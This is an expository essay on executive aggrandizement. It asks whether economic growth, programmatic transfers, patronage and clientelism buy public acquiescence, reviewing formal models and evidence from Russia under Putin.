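# Economic performance and patronage as ways of buying public acceptance of executive power grabs

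## What executive aggrandizement is and what it would mean to buy consent to it

Executive aggrandizement is an elected leader's step-by-step weakening of checks on the executive, mostly through legal means. These checks are the courts, legislatures, media, auditors and fair elections that can stop or remove an executive. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela (1999–2013), Vladimir Putin in Russia (from 2000), Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey (from 2003) and Viktor Orbán in Hungary (2010–2026) all weakened such checks while many of their citizens were getting richer or receiving new state benefits. This pattern suggests a bargain in which people accepted a more powerful leader in return for material gains. It is hard to establish whether there was one, partly because acceptance can involve several quite different states of mind and material gains can take several quite different forms.

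Bermeo (2016) coined the term "executive aggrandizement" in *On Democratic Backsliding*, which sorts democratic backsliding, the wider decline of democratic institutions, into different forms. In her account, elected executives dismantle checks on their power one at a time, through institutional changes that make it harder for the opposition to challenge them. Each change is either put to a vote of some kind or lawfully decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the product of a democratic mandate.

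Aggrandizement differs from a coup, in which soldiers or other state elites illegally oust the sitting executive. It also differs from a self-coup, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counts five self-coups in the 1990s and only one in a democracy, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Election-day fraud, such as stuffing ballot boxes or falsifying counts, is also distinct from aggrandizement, and observers report less of it than they used to. Aggrandizement often comes with slower manipulation of elections, such as keeping opponents off the ballot, packing the electoral commission, and spending public money on the incumbent's campaign. A junta can do without popular support, at least for a while, but a leader who works through referendums and legislative majorities has to keep winning votes, which is why the idea of buying support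 arises.

Rafael Correa used this method as president of Ecuador from 2007 to 2017. In 2007 he proposed electing a constitutional assembly, and 82 percent of voters agreed. The assembly sent Congress into permanent recess and took over its legislative work, and in 2008 64 percent of voters approved a new constitution. Correa then changed the rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats. Meanwhile, his redistributive programmes produced unprecedented falls in poverty and inequality. By 2013 his party held 73 percent of the seats in the legislature, and its nearest rival held under 9 percent. In December 2015 the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

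Bermeo credits the programmes and the legal changes together with crippling the legislative opposition, and the sequence of events does not show how much each contributed. Corruption and poor performance had also already discredited many of the established parties, so plenty of Ecuadorians may have seen little worth defending, with or without the new benefits. Freeman, in *Sidestepping the Constitution*, points to Ecuador's slow recovery and cautions that rebuilding constraints on an executive may take much longer than dismantling them.

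Laebens (2023), in *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, tightens Bermeo's definition by counting a leader as aggrandizing only if he weakens two things at roughly the same time: the government's accountability to courts, legislature and other oversight bodies, and its accountability to voters and the opposition. An attack on one alone might be ordinary institutional experimentation. She searched V-Dem, a database of country experts' ratings of democratic institutions, for democracies with significant declines within five years in both areas: at least one of five indicators of judicial and legislative oversight, and at least one of seven covering elections, media and civil society. After checking the candidates by hand, she identified 26 cases between 1989 and 2019. Only a minority ended in democratic breakdown. In most, the incumbent lost office, by constitutional procedure or otherwise.

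This matters for the supposed exchange of benefits for consent, because much of the research has focused on Chávez, Erdoğan and Orbán, who all greatly expanded their power. Studying only leaders who succeeded can show that benefits sometimes accompany success, but a fuller test would include leaders who handed out benefits and still fell.

### Four ways of not resisting

Acquiescence means not resisting a power grab, whether out of approval, indifference, dependence or fear. Citizens can approve of the grab itself or only of the person making it.

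Some people want the checks on executive power removed. *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding* (Carothers and Hartnett, 2024), which examines twelve countries where elected leaders eroded democracy, suggests that some supporters probably embrace attacks on the courts or on particular groups, sometimes as revenge for old wrongs. Other people like the leader and tolerate the attacks. The paper's clearest example is the Philippines under Rodrigo Duterte (2016–2022), where voters had doubts about his methods but thought he got results.

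Much of the public's indifference comes from how dull the changes are, and people who don't notice that a check on power has been removed behave much like people who don't care. Bermeo points out that new district boundaries or voter-registration procedures may seem too arcane to draw crowds into the streets, and that a government can dismiss the judges and journalists who do complain as special interests. Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, add that governments hide damaging clauses among harmless or even welcome ones in omnibus bills, which confuses opposition parties as well as ordinary citizens.

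Finally, some people object but keep quiet because they fear punishment or because their job, flat or contract depends on the government. For this reason, Carothers and Hartnett warn against taking the popularity of such leaders at face value. They write that many citizens are being "bludgeoned, bribed, or manipulated" into acquiescing.

From outside, all of these look like an incumbent winning elections and few people protesting. *Clientelism* (Hicken 2011) describes the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A local boss with no serious rival may be the best provider his voters could have, or he may have left them nobody else to turn to, and their compliance looks the same either way. Surveys help somewhat, but frightened respondents have good reason to lie.

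How much a leader needs from the public also depends on how he expands his power. Riedl and colleagues distinguish rule changes passed by a captured legislature, referendums that override the legislature, and unilateral power grabs that bypass other institutions. A leader who relies on a captured legislature needs people to keep electing the ruling party. One who calls a referendum needs them to turn out and vote for the change, while one who acts unilaterally may only need them to do nothing.

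### Four kinds of payment

The benefits differ in who gets them and, more importantly here, in whether an official can take them away from a particular person.

| Payment | Who receives it | What a recipient risks by backing the opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Most of the population, unevenly, through wages and jobs | Nothing personally |
| Programmatic transfer | Everyone who qualifies under published rules, whatever their politics | Nothing, as long as the rules hold |
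| Patronage | Supporters whom an official chooses | Future favours |
| Clientelism | People who give political support in return | The benefit itself |

*Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* (Stokes, Dunning and colleagues 2012) counts a benefit as programmatic only if its criteria are public and actually decide who gets what. Mexico's Progresa programme meets both conditions. It paid cash to mothers in 2.5 million families if their household income fell in the bottom fifth, their children stayed in school and the family attended medical check-ups. Audits found that the recipients closely matched these rules. An emergency food programme in Argentina had formal rules but does not qualify, because politicians altered the lists of recipients for partisan reasons in 85 of the 127 municipalities that one researcher studied.

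Programmatic policies can still be designed to win votes. In Thailand, Thaksin Shinawatra offered cheap health care and a debt moratorium for farmers to win over poor rural voters, but Hicken notes that people in constituencies that supported the opposition could still get the health cards and the debt relief. Singapore's government, by contrast, practiced clientelism, in which a benefit is given, or a threat withheld, on condition of political support. In the 1980s it began counting votes by ward, each roughly one apartment block, and tied housing services to the results, so blocks that supported the opposition could expect to come last for upgrades.

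Scholars define patronage differently. Stokes and colleagues reserve the word for benefits to a party's own members, typically public jobs, while Hicken treats it as one type of clientelism. For studying power grabs, it is more useful to define patronage broadly, as any job, contract or other benefit that an official gives to supporters at his own discretion, because this definition covers business owners as well as party workers. An official can give a friend a contract without conditions, but once the friend understands that the next contract depends on his loyalty, the arrangement is also clientelist.

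Growth and programmatic transfers can buy acquiescence only by making people satisfied or grateful, because no individual loses them for voting against the leader. Patronage and clientelism can work this way too, but they can also buy the silence of people who dislike the leader.

### The claim in three links

To say that benefits bought public acceptance of a power grab is really to make three claims:

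1. Benefits raised support for the leader.
2. That support would have been lower without them.
3. Supporters then let checks go that they would otherwise have defended.

The claim that benefits raise support would be weaker if recipients felt no warmer towards the leader than similar people who narrowly missed qualifying, or if approval ratings stayed flat as incomes rose. Support may also come before the benefits. Stokes and colleagues began with the standard theory that parties spend on voters who might be swayed, but reluctantly gave it up. Their 2013 book reports that firm party loyalists were repeatedly the main beneficiaries. So if a survey finds that beneficiaries strongly support the president, the reason may be that the president's party chose to pay people who were already supporters. To tell the difference, researchers need surveys from before the payments began or a programme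 with a sharp eligibility cutoff.

Whether support would have been lower without the benefits cannot be observed directly. Voters who are pleased with a new pension might have backed the same leader without it, perhaps for his nationalism or because the opposition was hopeless. Support that holds up after the payments shrink would count against a link between benefits and support, though not conclusively, since gratitude can outlast the money and a government that controls the news can hide the shortfall. Equally high support for comparable leaders who had little to hand out would also count against it. Nayib Bukele's approval in El Salvador has at times topped 90 percent, and Carothers and Hartnett attribute his popularity at least in part to harsh policies against crime. His case shows that a leader can be enormously popular without an economic boom, but not that booms elsewhere had no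 effect on support.

The claim that benefits persuade supporters to let checks on the executive go can fail in two opposite ways. Supporters might never have defended the courts, so there was nothing to buy, or they might defend them whatever benefits they receive. Poland under the Law and Justice party (2015–2023) shows some of both. According to Carothers and Hartnett, the party's attacks on democratic institutions barely troubled its core supporters but drove away some earlier, less committed backers and helped set off large protests before the 2023 election, which it lost. Testing the claim requires knowing what the same voters would have done about the constitutional court had they been poorer. A leader's rising approval rating in the year the leader packs the court does not show this.

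In these three links, benefits buy consent by raising support for the leader. Dependence on those benefits can work without the first two links. A civil servant who would lose her job for protesting may detest the leader and still say nothing. Benefits might therefore buy silence even if a study finds that they do not raise support.

### Coming to power and staying there

Carothers and Hartnett tested a different claim, more familiar in policy circles, that voters give up on democracy when it fails to deliver prosperity and elect someone who dismantles it. For each of their twelve countries, they looked at inequality, poverty and growth in the five years before the election that brought the eventual backslider to power. Inequality was falling in eight countries and roughly stable in the rest. Poverty fell in nine. Growth was relatively stable in most, and in Bangladesh, India, the Philippines,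 Poland and Turkey it was high by regional and global standards. Only Brazil, Hungary and Tunisia had a major downturn beforehand.

Most of these voters did not knowingly choose an autocrat either. Carothers and Hartnett count only three winners (Duterte, Donald Trump in 2016 and Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil in 2018) who campaigned on specific promises of systemic antidemocratic action. They conclude that the larger failure was that institutions did not restrain ambitious leaders once they were in office.

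Poland is a difficult case for the theory that poor delivery explains backsliding. Its economic record before 2015 was enviable and poverty had fallen substantially, yet the government lost to Law and Justice, which was helped by a vague desire for change and by well-aimed promises of new state benefits. The defeat also casts some doubt on one part of the purchase claim, that growth reliably buys support. The promises of specific benefits seem to have mattered more, although a single election with several causes is weak evidence.

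Fukuyama, Dann and Magaloni give delivery more weight, arguing in *Delivering for Democracy* that results for citizens are crucial both to support for democracy and to stopping backsliding. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024), a large cross-national study, finds that inequality is among the strongest predictors of where democracy erodes. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, a plain-language account of that research from the American teachers' union AFT, says that wealth and economic growth are not the key predictors.

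The disagreement over inequality may be smaller than it looks. Carothers and Hartnett studied only countries that backslid, so they cannot say how those countries differed from democracies that did not. They also compared each country's level of inequality mostly with those of its regional neighbours, and a country can be typical of its region and growing more equal while still being very unequal.

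The claim that a leader buys consent is about what he delivers once in office, and whether that keeps him there while he removes checks on his power. A country could elect such a leader in good times, for reasons unrelated to money, and he could still buy tolerance afterwards.

Some explanations of how these leaders stay in power don't involve buying consent. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) draw on sixteen cases and point to polarization, control of the legislature, and abuses that come in steps small enough to divide and disorient the opposition. *Democracy in Trouble* compares democracies that survived such a leader with similar ones that did not. It finds that leaders in the surviving democracies had made serious mistakes, including major policy blunders, while leaders in the others had mostly avoided or softened such mistakes, often by appealing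 to ethnic identity.

Payment is easier to see in Nicaragua. According to Carothers and Hartnett, Daniel Ortega used patronage to keep the support of the poor and lucrative contracts to keep the support of the business community during his first decade back in office after the 2006 election. He had returned to power, however, because his opponents split their vote and 38 percent was enough to win in the first round.

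## Why a voter might accept weaker checks in return for benefits: the formal models

The claim that benefits buy consent assumes that voters put some value on checks but would give them up for enough of something else. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this idea, which use equations to describe what voters and leaders want, what they know and in what order they act. A model can show what would have to be true for the trade to make sense, though not that any real voter made it. The models differ enough on these conditions that evidence can help to choose between them.

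### Disliking the power grab and voting for the leader anyway

The simplest version comes from Svolik (2017), in *When Polarization Trumps Civic Virtue*, an early draft of an article published in 2020. An incumbent, A, runs against a challenger, B. All voters dislike it when the incumbent manipulates the election, but they disagree about policy, which Svolik represents as a position on a line from left to right. Voter $i$ backs the incumbent when

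$$(x_i - x_B)^2 - (x_i - x_A)^2 > \gamma\mu^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the voter's ideal policy, and $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the policies the two candidates offer. The left-hand side is how much better the incumbent's policy suits her than the challenger's. On the right, $\mu$ is the amount of manipulation, measured by the vote lead it gives the incumbent, and $\gamma$ is the weight she puts on fair elections, which Svolik calls civic virtue.

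The model has no separate term for money, but a candidate's position on the line can represent how generous they would be with transfers. Only the difference between the candidates then affects the vote. A pension that the challenger would also pay gives the incumbent no advantage, and if both candidates offer the same policy, every voter with any civic virtue deserts an incumbent who manipulates. A leader who wants to use benefits to win tolerance for manipulation therefore has to convince voters that the opposition would take those benefits away. Economic growth does little to win that tolerance unless voters think it would stop under someone else.

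In one example, the candidates stand at $\frac{1}{4}$ and $-\frac{1}{4}$, $\gamma$ is 2, and the voters are spread evenly between $-\frac{1}{2}$ and $\frac{1}{2}$. The incumbent does best by manipulating enough to gain a lead of 12.5 points. This drives away about 3 percent of the electorate, all of them near the middle, and he wins by roughly 53 to 47. If half of the voters move to the two extremes, his best level of manipulation doubles to a lead of 25 points, and he wins by about 56 to 44. Voters in the second electorate care just as much about fair elections, but more of them would lose too much under the challenger to abandon the incumbent.

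In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) extend the model to several issues and give each its own weight. A voter who cares intensely about one issue behaves much like a voter with extreme opinions. This makes the model more useful for studying benefits, since someone who lives on a state pension may hold moderate views and still have too much to lose by voting for the other side. Using a survey experiment, they estimate that the weight American voters give to democracy, relative to party and policy, is 18 percent.

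### Wanting the check gone

Svolik's voter gives up something she values, but the poor voters in Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik's *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (2013) gain from the removal of the check itself. Acemoglu and his coauthors ask why a majority would vote for fewer checks if checks stop politicians from enriching themselves. In December 1999, for example, 72 percent of those who voted in Venezuela approved Chávez's new constitution, and in January 2009, 61 percent of Bolivian voters approved one that greatly increased the powers of President Evo Morales.

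The model has a poor majority and a rich minority. The government taxes everyone at the same rate, up to some maximum, and can pass the money to the poor, to the rich, or to politicians as rents (the scarce thing that politicians control here is their office). Events happen in this order:

1. Voters decide in a referendum whether the constitution will include checks.
2. They elect a president and a legislator. The poor elect a president from their own group, who cares both about his own money and about the income of the poor.
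3. Everyone learns whether the rich have managed to organize themselves to offer bribes. The chance that they have is $q$.
4. If they have, they make their offers.
5. The president sets taxes, transfers and rents. If there are checks, the legislator can redirect the rents. If there are none, the president decides everything.

Without checks, the president taxes at the maximum rate. He keeps an amount $R^*$, beyond which he would rather give money to the poor than keep it, and the poor get the rest. Because this is already the policy he prefers, the rich would have to pay him more to change it than the change would save them, so they don't pay him.

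With checks, the legislator would take any rents the president set aside for himself, so the president sets none aside and all the revenue goes to the poor, which is the best result they can get. But because he receives no rents, he values the first money anyone offers him very highly and is cheap to bribe. If he cares enough about money, the rich can bribe him to give all the revenue to them and none to the poor.

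So the poor have to choose between a certain loss and a risk. Removing the checks costs them $R^*$ for sure, while keeping them costs the whole transfer with probability $q$. They vote for removal when

$$q > \frac{R^*}{\bar{\tau}\bar{y}}$$

where $\bar{\tau}$ is the highest possible tax rate and $\bar{y}$ is average income, so that $\bar{\tau}\bar{y}$ is the most revenue the government can raise per person (with $R^*$ also counted per person). If the president cares more about the poor, the rich can't persuade him to abandon them completely, and a bribe does less damage. The condition is then $q > v'(R^*)R^*/v(R^*)$, where $v$ is the president's satisfaction from money and $v'$ is the extra satisfaction from one more unit.

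A hypothetical country of 100 people, 80 of them poor, illustrates the first condition. Its total income is 1,000 and its maximum tax rate is 40 percent, so the government can raise 400. An unchecked president keeps 100, which leaves 300, or 3.75 for each poor person. A checked president hands over all 400, or 5 each, unless the rich bribe him, in which case the poor get nothing. A poor voter is therefore better off without checks if $q$, the chance of bribery, is above 100/400, or one in four. If it is 40 percent, she can expect only 3 on average with checks. If it is 10 percent, she can expect 4.5 and is better off keeping them.

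Voters are more likely to remove checks when courts are weak. If honest judges catch a share $s$ of bribes, the effective chance of bribery falls to $(1-s)q$, and if they catch all of them, the poor always keep the checks. A leader who damages the courts therefore also strengthens the case for removing whatever checks remain. A large pool of revenue to redistribute, from oil for example, also favors removal because $R^*$ becomes small by comparison. So does high inequality, in a version of the model that describes politicians' preferences differently. As the rich become better organized and more able to bribe, their income rises until the poor respond by abolishing the checks, and then it drops.

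The result also depends on voters trusting that the leader wants to redistribute. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if politicians cared only about their own money, the poor would never want to remove checks, because an unchecked president would keep everything.

Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) offer as evidence case studies of Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela, where presidents argued that an "oligarchy" controlled the other branches of government. They concede that the presidents' speeches do not explicitly say that checks make presidents cheaper to buy. A president who wants more power has reason to blame oligarchs whether or not they are bribing anyone, so the rhetoric is consistent with the model but is weak evidence for it. Their 2011 working paper also reported evidence from a Latin American survey of voters' attitudes, but the abstract of the 2013 version mentions only the case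 studies.

### Transfers in place of political rights

Outside democracies, scholars have long described an "authoritarian bargain", in which citizens give up political influence in exchange for economic security. Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef (2009), in *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains*, turned it into a model and tested it. Their ruler controls some rents and would like to keep them all and set policy as he pleases. Citizens can rise up against him. If they succeed, they take the rents and choose the policy, and if they fail, they get no transfers and the policy he likes best. To stay safe, he has to offer a package that they like at least as much as this gamble:

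$$u\left(\frac{S}{N}\right) + v(x) \;\geq\; p\left[u\left(\frac{R}{N}\right) + 1\right] + (1-p)\,v(x_d)$$

Here $S$ is the total the ruler pays in transfers, $N$ is the number of citizens, $x$ is the policy he adopts, $R$ is the available rents, $p$ is the chance that an uprising succeeds, and $x_d$ is the ruler's favourite policy. The functions $u$ and $v$ are the citizens' satisfaction from money and from policy, and the 1 is their satisfaction when they get exactly the policy they want. Money and influence are substitutes in this model, because the ruler can offer less of one if he offers more of the other.

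An increase in rents should always raise transfers, but it could either raise or lower citizens' political influence. Citizens have more to gain from overthrowing a rich ruler, so he has to offer them a better package, but he also finds it less painful to give up money than influence. If $p$ rises, both transfers and influence should rise.

The test covered up to 80 countries between 1975 and 1999, including many that held contested elections but fell short of full democracy. Desai and colleagues jointly estimated one equation for social spending per person and another for each country's score on Polity, a widely used index of democracy. They measured rents by the government's non-tax revenue. A country with 10 percent more non-tax revenue per person had about 2 percent more social spending per person and a slightly lower democracy score. The link with democracy is statistically clear, but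 the estimate implies that doubling non-tax revenue goes with a fall of only 1 to 2 percent of the index's full range. Among established democracies, revenue and the democracy score were not linked.

Other results fit the theory less well. Instability should have raised both transfers and rights, but it was associated with lower welfare spending and more rights. The bargain also tended to break down in military and highly repressive regimes.

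The test measures what rulers did, so it does not show whether citizens agreed to anything. A government with plenty of revenue can afford both pensions and riot police, and the figures would look much the same if the police were mainly what kept citizens from resisting. Desai and colleagues included military spending to account for a ruler's capacity to repress, but they left the actual level of repression out of the model.

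### The payment can stop and the check stays lost

Because of the role of $p$ in this model, a ruler pays citizens more when they are more likely to remove him and less when they are less likely to. An elected leader who wins consent to take over the courts and the electoral commission has lowered that likelihood. The next year he can cut the benefit, and citizens who feel cheated have fewer ways to respond. Economists call this a commitment problem because nothing holds the leader to his promise to keep paying, even if he makes it sincerely. The problem does not arise in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, which has only one round of policy and a president who still cares about the poor at the end of it.

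A simple calculation over two years, again with invented numbers, shows how much this ought to matter. Suppose a working check is worth 10 a year to a voter, because a leader she can remove steals less and provides more. The leader offers her a benefit $b$ this year if she lets the check go, and she puts the chance that he will pay it again next year at $r$. She expects the check to stay lost and cares about both years equally. She can expect to receive $b + rb$ and to lose 20, so she should accept only if

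$$b > \frac{20}{1+r}$$

If the voter is certain that the executive will pay again, a benefit of 10 is enough. At even odds she should ask for more than 13, and if she expects the money to stop after one year, she should ask for 20. The further ahead she looks, the larger a single payment has to be, and it would have to exceed 100 to make up for ten years without the check. A voter who thinks only about this year accepts 10 regardless of what happens later.

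Now suppose the leader removes the check in two halves, one each year, and pays the voter 6 each time. If she judges each step separately, she sees a gain of 6 against a loss of 5 and accepts twice. But the first half is still missing in the second year, so over the two years she receives 12 and loses 15. From the third year on she loses 10 a year, and the leader has no further reason to pay her. If she didn't notice the steps at all, the leader wouldn't have to pay her anything. This is one way to read Haggard and Kaufman's finding that small, incremental abuses disorient the opposition.

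Gradual steps can also work on attentive voters. Grillo and Prato (2019) describe leaders who challenge a democratic norm and then partly back down, which lowers the standard by which voters judge them. In their model, voters punish sudden and serious attacks on democracy, but elections do not protect against gradual ones and sometimes encourage them.

The commitment problem is milder while elections can still remove the leader. If he needs to win again in four years, he has a reason to keep providing the benefits, no matter what he has done to the constitutional court, so a voter could reasonably set $r$ fairly high. But $r$ falls as he gains control over elections, and by then she can no longer renegotiate.

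### When far-sighted voters still agree

The calculation took the value of the check as given. *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski 2023) explains that value by assuming that voters care about democracy only because it lets them replace a bad leader with a better one. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues 2024), a survey of recent models, describes how this works. In each period the incumbent faces a new challenger, who either shares the voters' preferences or is further from them than the incumbent is. The incumbent can tilt the system in his favour, which raises his chance of staying in office even after he loses the voters' support, and these advantages accumulate. If he does this when facing a challenger whose preferences are further from theirs, voters have to choose between the better policy he offers now and the ability to replace him later.

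Backsliding can then happen in two ways. If voters find the incumbent very appealing, or expect few good challengers, the ability to replace him is worth little to them, so they keep supporting him and knowingly let him entrench himself. If they find him very unappealing, they will vote against him whatever he does, so he can stay in office only through manipulation. Luo and Przeworski find that democracy is safe only when the incumbent's appeal lies between these extremes, and even then citizens must allow the more appealing incumbents some extra security in office.

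The effect of benefits therefore depends on how popular the leader already is. Benefits that add to a popular leader's support push him towards the range where voters consent. The same benefits from a widely disliked leader might make him electable, and so give him something to lose by cheating. The model also explains why voters can consent in return for very little. In Ecuador under Correa, many of the established parties had discredited themselves, so the power to bring one of them back may have been worth little to most voters. In the two-year calculation, if a check were worth 2 a year instead of 10, the leader would need to offer at most 4 in benefits to make up for its loss.

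### What voters would have to know

All of these models assume that voters know a lot. Svolik's voters see exactly how much the incumbent manipulates. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, poor voters know how likely bribery is and how much an unchecked president would keep, and they vote explicitly on the checks in a referendum. Luo and Przeworski's voters recognize each step as it happens and foresee where it leads. Real leaders often hide the steps, for instance in omnibus bills. In some other models, which belong with the discussion of media control, leaders also censor the news.

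In a model by Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, which Grillo and colleagues review, voters can't tell whether the incumbent is an ideologue who wants more authority to carry out his policies or a "closet autocrat" who wants power for itself. They accept increases in his authority up to a limit, which is higher when they badly want policy change and lower when they think closet autocrats are common. Voters who are strongly committed to democracy can therefore still lose it, and regret their choice when they find out who they elected. Their votes alone would not show whether they had misjudged the incumbent or knowingly accepted weaker checks in return for benefits.

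Some of these assumptions can be tested. Experiments can vary a candidate's policies and respect for democratic rules separately to see which affects people's choices more. Surveys can test whether support for removing checks comes from people who believe that the rich buy politicians, as Acemoglu and colleagues would predict, or from people who expect the opposition to cancel their benefits, as Svolik's trade-off would require. Researchers can also study real elections, such as Istanbul's 2019 mayoral election, which the Turkish authorities annulled and reran with the same two main candidates. Grillo and colleagues report Svolik's finding that changes in who turned out hurt the ruling party more than supporters switching sides did. In Svolik's model of the trade-off, however, voters can punish a candidate only by switching sides.

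It is harder to test whether voters notice gradual steps. *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (Yeung 2025) reports an experiment in which 4,234 participants saw violations one after another. As the violations accumulated, a majority of American respondents were willing to vote the incumbent out. This is evidence against the idea that people will put up with anything if it comes slowly enough. But the experiment presented each violation to participants, so it can only show how people react to steps they have seen.

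Other quantities in the models are nearly impossible to observe, such as how often the rich would have bribed a president if the checks had stayed in place, or what a voter would have demanded had she known that the payments would stop. The research also relies heavily on hypothetical choices. Of the 27 empirical papers on voters that Grillo and colleagues classify, 23 use experimental data.

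## Rising incomes and presidential approval: Russia in the 2000s

Russia under Putin offers some evidence of how people respond to power grabs when their own wages are rising, which experiments with hypothetical candidates can't show. Between 1999 and 2008, incomes grew fast, pollsters regularly asked Russians whether they approved of the president, and Putin removed one check on his power after another. The main benefit to Russians was economic growth, which can win acquiescence only by making people pleased with the leader.

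Economic voting means rewarding or punishing a government for the state of the economy. For it to help a leader take power from other institutions, incomes must rise, and people must notice, credit the president, and show their support in polls and elections. Politicians and officials who might have resisted him must then see how popular he is and decide not to. None of this requires citizens to think about courts or governors.

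Rosenfeld (2018), in *The Popularity Costs of Economic Crisis under Electoral Authoritarianism*, explains that popularity matters even to governments that hold unfair elections, because those that lose it have to rely more on fraud and force and become more exposed to protests and to desertion by their own allies. Political scientist Daniel Treisman described the effects of low and high popularity in Russia in a talk summarized in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Return* (2011). When food shortages in 1990–91 pushed Mikhail Gorbachev's ratings to a record low, his officials began to defy his orders and some of them staged a coup. Putin's high ratings, by contrast, dampened opposition and made it easier for him to carry out his plans. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Soviet Union was also breaking up, which gave officials other reasons to disobey Gorbachev.

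### The boom and the lost checks

In *Mission to Moscow*, published in early 2008, McFaul and Stoner-Weiss report that Russia's economy had grown by an average of 6.7 percent a year under Putin, and that real disposable income had risen by more than 10 percent a year since 2000. Between 1999 and 2006, unemployment fell from 12 to 6 percent and poverty, on one measure, from 41 to 14 percent. Oil prices began to climb in 1998, dipped slightly between 2000 and 2002, and then rose past $100 a barrel. In *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, Treisman (2010) values the country's oil and gas output at $476 per person in 1998 and $2,765 in 2006, at world prices.

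His paper also identifies what drove growth at different times, which the table sets beside the main checks that Putin weakened.

| Period | Checks weakened | Main source of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | Seven presidential envoys take charge of federal agencies in the regions, and a new law starts to remove governors from the upper house of parliament (2000). Gazprom, the state-led gas company, takes over NTV, a critical television network (2001). | The cheaper rouble after the 1998 financial crisis |
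| 2001–2004 | Putin's party, United Russia, gains control of the lower house, the Duma, with help from television and the governors (December 2003). Putin announces that he will appoint governors (September 2004). | Higher output of oil and minerals, at least as much as higher prices |
| 2005–2008 | The last elections for governor take place (February 2005). A new election law raises the share of votes a party needs for seats from 5 to 7 percent and abolishes single-member districts (2005). Police break up opposition rallies (spring 2007). | Higher oil prices, more than before |

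Putin's first steps to concentrate power came when the recovery was only a year or two old and the largest oil revenues were still to come, so Russians can't have accepted them in return for years of prosperity. Putin was already popular for another reason. *Questioning Putin's Popularity* (2018) notes that the war he began in Chechnya had wide public support in 1999 and 2000. Prosperity could better explain why Russians accepted the end of elections for governor, which followed five years of growth. But Putin announced that change days after the terrorist attack on a school in Beslan and presented it as a way to strengthen the state against terrorism.

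### How closely approval followed the economy

Treisman (2011), in *Presidential Popularity in a Hybrid Regime*, tested whether Russians judged their presidents by the economy, as voters in liberal democracies do. Scholars had often assumed that leaders like Putin owed their popularity to nationalism, foreign threats and control of the news. Treisman compared approval ratings of Boris Yeltsin and Putin since 1991, which swung from one extreme to the other, with an index of how people saw current and future economic conditions. He then checked whether this sentiment followed the real economy.

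Approval of both Yeltsin and Putin closely followed economic sentiment. That sentiment mostly reflected real wages, demand for labour and unpaid wages, although propaganda sometimes distorted it. Treisman concludes that differences between the economies they presided over explain most of the contrast between Yeltsin's decline and Putin's popularity. As The Moscow Times (2019) describes the result, Yeltsin would have been much more popular with Putin's economy, and Putin much less popular with Yeltsin's.

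Treisman compared Putin's approval from 2000 to 2010 with the share of Russians who called the economy good minus the share who called it bad. The correlation was 0.61. Squaring that gives 0.37, so economic sentiment alone accounts for a little over a third of the variation in Putin's ratings. His approval differed from what sentiment would predict during presidential campaigns, after the 2002 siege of a Moscow theatre and during the 2008 war over South Ossetia.

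The economy may also explain changes in Putin's approval better than its high level. *Questioning Putin's Popularity* argues that his record was too mixed to justify such high ratings, and that leaders sustain ratings like these only in authoritarian states. Barack Obama's approval reached the 60s only in his first year, and no British prime minister had passed 60 percent since the end of 2001. The article also objects that press freedom is the only feature of authoritarian rule in Treisman's model, and that it is a poor measure of how much media bias affects a president's approval. Both accounts could be right if rising wages pushed approval up from month to month while a lack of visible rivals kept it higher than it would be in a democracy. In that case, Putin's earlier removal of checks on his power produced some of the popularity that helped him remove more.

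### Who deserved the credit

Treisman (2010) estimates that higher oil prices, which Putin did not control, can explain 25 to 33 percentage points of the 72 percent rise in Russia's GDP between 1999 and 2007. Much of the rest also owed little to him. As McFaul and Stoner-Weiss point out, the recovery began before he took office, after a devaluation and spending cuts by a government that included Communists. Other post-Soviet economies were recovering too, and Russia's fell from second fastest-growing among them in 2000 to thirteenth by 2005. Putin did keep the budget sound and pass tax and land reforms that Yeltsin's officials had drafted, so an informed voter could have given him some credit, though much less than he got.

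Russians were fairly well informed about the economy. Rosenfeld combined regional statistics with two surveys, taken in November 2008 and November 2009, of more than 67,000 people in 68 regions. People in regions with worse economic conditions rated the economy lower, and those who rated it lower were less likely to say they would vote for United Russia. People who thought the media were biased relied more on what they could see around them. The economy also affected support for the party more where the party dominated regional politics, because voters had nobody else to hold responsible. A leader who pushes his rivals aside therefore gets more of the credit or blame for how the economy performs.

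But voters can know that their region is doing badly without knowing why. The slump covered by those surveys began as a global financial crisis, yet voters still punished the ruling party for local conditions. They may have been judging how well it handled the crisis, or simply blaming whoever was in charge.

In Svolik's model, voters tolerate an abuse in return for a benefit only if they expect to lose that benefit under the challenger. Any Russian president would have received the oil money, but a voter could still have reasoned that another president would waste it, and the 1990s gave her grounds for thinking so. Otherwise she was supporting Putin in return for something he had not provided.

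Treisman argues that Putin's popularity gave him an opportunity to make the political system either more or less democratic. If the Kremlin's candidate in 2000 had been a more committed democrat, the same boom might have helped sustain democratic reforms.

### Whether Russians meant it

All of this evidence comes from polls, and people who fear the state may lie to pollsters. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, review a series of list experiments they designed to address this problem. They randomly split respondents into two groups. Respondents in one group see the names of three politicians and say how many they support, but not which ones. Those in the other group see the same names plus Putin's. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people who support Putin, without anyone having to reveal their own view of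 him.

In January 2015 the averages were 1.11 and 1.92, a difference of 0.81, which implies that 81 percent supported him. When the interviewers asked directly, 86 percent said they did. Four such experiments in January and March gave estimates of 79 to 81 percent, compared with 86 to 88 percent from direct questions. Each experimental estimate could be off by about ten points either way.

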